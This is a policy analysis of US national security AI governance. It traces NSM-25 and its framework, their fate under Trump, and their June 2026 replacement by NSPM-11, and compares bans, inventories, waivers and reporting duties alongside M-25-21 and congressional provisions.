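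Another article in Just Security called for more detailed inventories of national security AI than the framework required. Each entry would cover the system's intended and actual uses, whether other agencies used it for immigration or law enforcement, its data inputs and outputs, and how staff worked with it. Most of these details would be as useful to a reviewer with a security clearance as to the public. The critics therefore seem to have had a stronger argument than the government on independent review, but a weaker one on publishing full inventories.

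### Whether NSM-25 survived the change of president

President Biden left office before most of the deadlines. Agencies had until December 8, 2024 to form the group of chief AI officers, and until December 23 to appoint those officers and set up governance boards. Departmental guidance and the minimum practices were due on April 22, 2025, three months into Trump's term. New data management policies and the first progress reports were due on July 21.

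Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for NSM-25, on his first day in office, as his letter to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. Three days later, he issued Executive Order 14179, *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed officials to review the policies that stemmed from the revoked order and, if necessary, suspend or revise those that conflicted with the new administration's aims.

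NSM-25 fell within that review because its opening section described it as fulfilling Executive Order 14110, but neither order of January 2025 appears to have ended it. That month, Zach Shaw (2025) wrote in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on the first day and that its significance was unclear. Later that year, a participant in Just Security's podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* said that NSM-25 was so far "still in place".

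The government's own documents provide stronger evidence. After ODNI amended its AI directive to reflect Trump's first orders, the directive still instructed agencies to follow NSM-25 and the framework. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) stated that it "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and associated guidance, which would have been unnecessary if NSM-25 had already lapsed. NSM-25 therefore seems to have stayed formally in force for just over 19 months, more than 16 of them under Trump.

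Agencies may still have paid less attention to it during that time. Staff who expected a new policy had little reason to build elaborate procedures for the old one, and some of the rules had become harder to follow. For example, one of the framework's high-impact categories referred to a list in OMB's M-24-10, which OMB replaced with M-25-21 in 2025. The framework allowed for successor policies in general but did not specify what would happen to that category. However, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the rescission said that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption", which suggests that it had some effect, although this is a political justification and weak evidence of what agencies did.

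### What agencies published

The ODNI directive is the clearest published result of NSM-25. ODNI issued it three months before departmental guidance was due, and still included it in its public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026. But the directive left much of the detail to later guidance, including how agencies should keep their inventories and when they could use AI to analyze information about Americans.

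ODNI also released interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*. Officials must have written the guidance before NSM-25 was issued, because its text calls the memorandum "forthcoming". The guidance cites the framework as one source of protections for AI that uses commercially available information.

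According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, a DHS directive barred the use of AI for unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring and for improper profiling based on characteristics such as race and national origin. Under the framework, departments were to add prohibitions of this kind and publish them. It is not clear whether DHS wrote the directive for that purpose or whether the directive applied to national security systems.

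The waiver totals are the most notable gap. The intelligence community's public AI page, a natural place for them, listed no waiver totals or added categories in July or November 2026. In July, the Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* listed only the 2020 principles, the 2020 ethics guide, the framework and the interim guidance. In November, the Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* listed the same four documents, with "AI" changed to "SI", for super intelligence, in their titles.

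ODNI may have had no category list to publish, because departments had to publish one only if they had added categories. The framework made no exception to the waiver total for a year without waivers, though it set no date for the first total. The minimum practices took effect in April 2025, so a full year had passed by April 2026, about six weeks before the rescission. ODNI should probably have published at least one total by then. It may have counted the waivers without releasing the figure, published it somewhere else, or never produced it.

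The public record would look the same whether agencies delivered all of their inventories, waiver notices and progress reports to the White House on time or delivered none of them. The ODNI and DHS documents also don't show what the Departments of Justice, State and Energy produced, or whether anyone sought the missing records through freedom-of-information requests or lawsuits.

The FBI's extension of its ethics reviews to AI on national security systems is one change in practice that has independent support. The public knows about it from the Justice Department's audit, not from any report that NSM-25 required.

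## The June 2026 replacement and what it changed

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Section 3(f), a single sentence, ended NSM-25 "and associated guidance" immediately. It set no transition period and gave no instructions for the inventories and waivers agencies already had. Most of the document is about getting AI to military and intelligence staff faster, and it leaves the detailed safeguards to a later policy.

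### The four pillars

The White House memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise", which means the Pentagon, the intelligence community, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. The memorandum groups its policy under four "pillars".

The first two, adoption and adaptation, cover how quickly agencies adopt AI and where they get it. Agencies must find missions that AI could improve, remove unnecessary barriers, and give staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. They should draw on a range of suppliers, and customize or build their own systems when security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

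The third pillar, assurance, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11 defines each term. A system is controllable, for example, if staff can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Agencies must also test and evaluate their systems. These standards mostly concern whether AI does what its operators want, so they would not stop an agency from using a dependable tool for a harmful purpose.

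The fourth pillar, accountability, comes closest to the old bans. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance clause largely restates existing law, as some of the framework's bans did. The speech clause is broader than its predecessor, which barred only "unlawfully" suppressing speech. However, NSPM-11 defines neither censorship nor ideological bias. If an agency used AI to find foreign propaganda accounts and passed the list to a social media company, lawyers might disagree about whether that was censorship or counterintelligence.

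NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that these clauses respond to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

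### The policy that section 3(c) ordered

Section 3(c) gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems. The committee is an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems. A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* set out the committee's structure and the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for those systems.

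The governance policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements", but section 3(c) does not specify what agencies should report, or to whom. Its one substantive instruction is that the policy should be as consistent as possible, "to the extent appropriate", with the rules for ordinary federal systems, such as OMB's M-25-21. M-25-21 is therefore the best available guide to what the new policy might contain.

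In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). M-25-21 kept the yearly public inventory that M-24-10 had required of ordinary agencies. That inventory covers far more than the framework's inventory did.

Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency explains what problem each tool should solve, what it produces, what data it relies on and whether a vendor supplied it. For high-impact uses already in full operation, the agency also reports whether it has tested the tool and assessed its impact. Agencies can report 20 routine kinds of use collectively, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents. They can withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but they can't withhold information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

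Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights, access to services, health, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A use can still be high-impact if a human is involved in the decision. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons, a procedure the framework did not have.

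For high-impact uses, agencies must follow largely the same practices as under the framework, including testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and operator training. Agencies must also, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, and let users and the public submit feedback.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice on grounds similar to the framework's, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. If a use is too sensitive to disclose, the agency still publishes how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

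The earlier example was a tool that scores travelers for links to terrorism. If a border agency ran it on an ordinary system, OMB's list would probably cover it, since the list includes risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry. The agency would have to include the tool in its inventory, and a traveler might be able to appeal. If the tool is part of a national security system, M-25-21 excludes it, and the framework hasn't covered it since June 5, 2026, either.

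Even a close copy of M-25-21 would not restore the framework's bans, because M-25-21 contains no list of prohibited uses. It also exempts the intelligence community from its inventory and its high-impact rules, though it encourages those agencies to follow the high-impact rules. The new policy could therefore cite M-25-21 as a reason either to impose safeguards on the CIA and the NSA or to exempt them.

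### Old and new rules compared

| Item | NSM-25 and the framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Nine prohibited uses, most with qualifiers | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped; a broader speech ban replaced the old one |
| High-impact safeguards | Minimum practices, including risk assessment and independent review | A general duty to test AI, but no high-impact category | Testing kept; the rest left to later policy |
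| Inventory | Yearly list of high-impact uses for the agency head and the national security adviser | Unspecified "reporting requirements" | Left to later policy |
| Waivers of safeguards | One-year limit and notice within three days | No provision | Left to later policy |
| Public reports | Waiver totals, added categories and parts of oversight reports | No duty to publish them | Dropped unless later policy restores them |
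| Oversight officers | Chief AI officers, governance boards and civil liberties officials | Responsibility rests with commanders and agency heads | Dropped from NSPM-11, though other laws and directives still require some |
| Progress reports to the president | Yearly for at least five years | No equivalent | Dropped |

Removing a ban does not necessarily make the practice lawful or mean that agencies have adopted it. For example, NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but the policy of keeping a human involved in decisions to use them predates the framework. The ban on AI making the final decision on an asylum claim is a clearer loss, because neither NSPM-11 nor M-25-21 contains an equivalent.

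NSPM-11 sets out one detailed waiver procedure, which applies to contracts. If an agency needs to keep working with a company whose contract it should otherwise end, it can make an exception for up to a year. The agency's head must personally report the exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. NSPM-11 has no comparable requirement to tell the White House when an agency starts using an untested surveillance tool.

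Congress separately preserved some of the earlier arrangements in law. The December 2025 defense act, which requires intelligence agencies to track how their AI performs, also made their chief AI officer positions statutory, according to the copy in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). Section 6603, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the director of national intelligence to apply the community's AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models on classified networks. Trump could not rescind these statutory duties by memorandum.

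The sections are much less detailed than the framework, however. They do not require inventories of high-impact uses, and they neither restrict nor endorse waivers. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, called them "threadbare" by comparison, but welcomed them as a sign that Congress considered national security AI its business as well as the president's.

### Whether the 2020 principles survived

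NSPM-11 does not define "associated guidance". The phrase must include the framework, which the White House wrote to carry out NSM-25. It is less clear whether the phrase also includes ODNI's 2020 principles and ethics guide, which NSPM-11 does not name.

The main reason to think the principles survived is that ODNI published them during Trump's first term, more than four years before NSM-25. The second Trump administration also treated them as separate guidance. In a footnote to M-25-21, Vought named them among existing guidelines for national security AI, alongside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The footnote did not mention NSM-25 or the framework, although both were still in force.

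Another reason is that the 2022 law ties the director's AI policies to the 2020 documents or their successors, and NSPM-11 does not offer a successor. A president can withdraw executive guidance, but it would be a stretch to read a vague phrase as withdrawing documents that Congress had named, especially as NSPM-11 must be carried out "consistent with applicable law".

ODNI's January 2025 directive connected the 2020 documents to NSM-25 by requiring agencies to follow both, which is the best argument on the other side. But this makes the directive a better candidate for "associated guidance" than the principles. If the directive no longer applied, the principles would become voluntary again, because the directive made them mandatory. The directive also helps carry out laws that NSPM-11 could not repeal, so ODNI will more likely have to revise it than abandon it. Under NSPM-11, agencies must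 update their policies once the new guidance is out.

The intelligence community's public AI page is weaker evidence. In November 2026 it still listed the 2020 documents, but it also listed the rescinded framework, so being listed there does not show that a document is in force. The 2020 principles probably survived, mainly because of their date and the 2022 law.

### Competing readings

The White House fact sheet released with NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, blamed NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. It gave no example of a project NSM-25 had delayed or a vendor it had favored. It also praised the Pentagon for reaching agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to put their technology on classified networks. NSM-25 was still formally in force then, so it evidently did not prevent rapid adoption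 or the use of several vendors. It may have slowed particular projects, since the required assessments and tests take time.

Civil liberties advocates had the opposite complaint. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that NSPM-11 promised to respect rights but removed the concrete steps for doing so. It also objected to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

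EPIC's first point is right about the text of NSPM-11, but it leaves out section 3(c), which orders a new policy. That policy could bring back risk assessments, independent review, inventories and waiver reports. If it followed M-25-21 closely and applied to intelligence agencies, some of the new rules could be stricter than the old ones. But the White House removed the existing safeguards before writing replacements, when it could have kept the framework in force for another 90 days. EPIC's criticism therefore holds until a new policy takes effect, and it may hold permanently for the bans.

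The point about citizens is partly right. NSPM-11's wording on privacy laws and on the duty to keep accountability up to date is limited to citizens, but its general requirement that AI use be consistent with constitutional protections is not. The narrower wording could not take away anyone's legal rights, but it might influence whose interests officials consider when the law leaves them a choice. That matters most in immigration, where many of the people affected are not citizens.

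Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies. Both presidents wanted faster adoption and made humans responsible for the results. He seems right about the general aims, particularly for the military, but his view is less convincing for the intelligence agencies, which lost specific bans, reporting deadlines and a duty to publish waiver totals.

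Horowitz worried more about implementation. Holding commanders and agency heads accountable works only if the people above them respect institutional checks, and Horowitz doubted that this White House did. A Pentagon strategy gives this concern some support because it treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Kraus (2026), who quoted the strategy in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, argued that the department might carry out Congress's safety provisions less cautiously than their wording suggests.

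Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, viewed NSPM-11 more favorably, describing it as a way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it did not build. Agencies would write assurance requirements into their contracts, test models themselves, and switch suppliers if one became unreliable. Biden's approach had relied more on voluntary testing through NIST.

Contracts can address the risk that a vendor will switch off a system, but they protect much less against misuse by the agency that bought it. A guarantee that a model will follow the agency's instructions also covers bad instructions. Nguyen recognized that the Anthropic dispute had left open who decides what counts as lawful use, and wanted Congress to set the limits, including a statutory ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

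The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also responded supportively. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the memorandum's calls for updated military AI policies and more technical staff.

### What followed by December 2026

It is unclear whether the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB issued the governance policy by the September 3 deadline. NSPM-11 did not require them to publish it, so agencies may already be following a policy that the public has not seen.

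The classified annex was due on the same day. It would be secret even if the White House met the deadline, and it could include rules on particular uses of AI. Two more documents were due on October 3: a joint strategy on AI risk management with baseline security practices, and standard methods for testing national security AI. White House officials were to review both before publication, and the testing methods might be published only in part. It is not clear whether agencies finished either document, or whether ODNI revised its 2025 directive. NSPM-11 set no fixed date for that revision, because agencies were to update their policies after receiving the new guidance.

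The Pentagon also had until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rushed revision if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The outcome is also unclear. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should know more than the public does.

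Lawmakers were considering further rules for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on reviewing how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting, labeling AI output in targeting work, reporting novel uses of AI, and improving the intelligence community's AI policies and standards. The committee approved the bill in May, before NSPM-11, so the bill was not a response to the rescission.

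The House and Senate drafts of the defense bill focused on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues found that the House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, much longer than NSPM-11 allowed. It would also require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version set out more detailed rules but did not directly address the directive's existing waiver process. Both were still drafts in July, and the final text could differ substantially.
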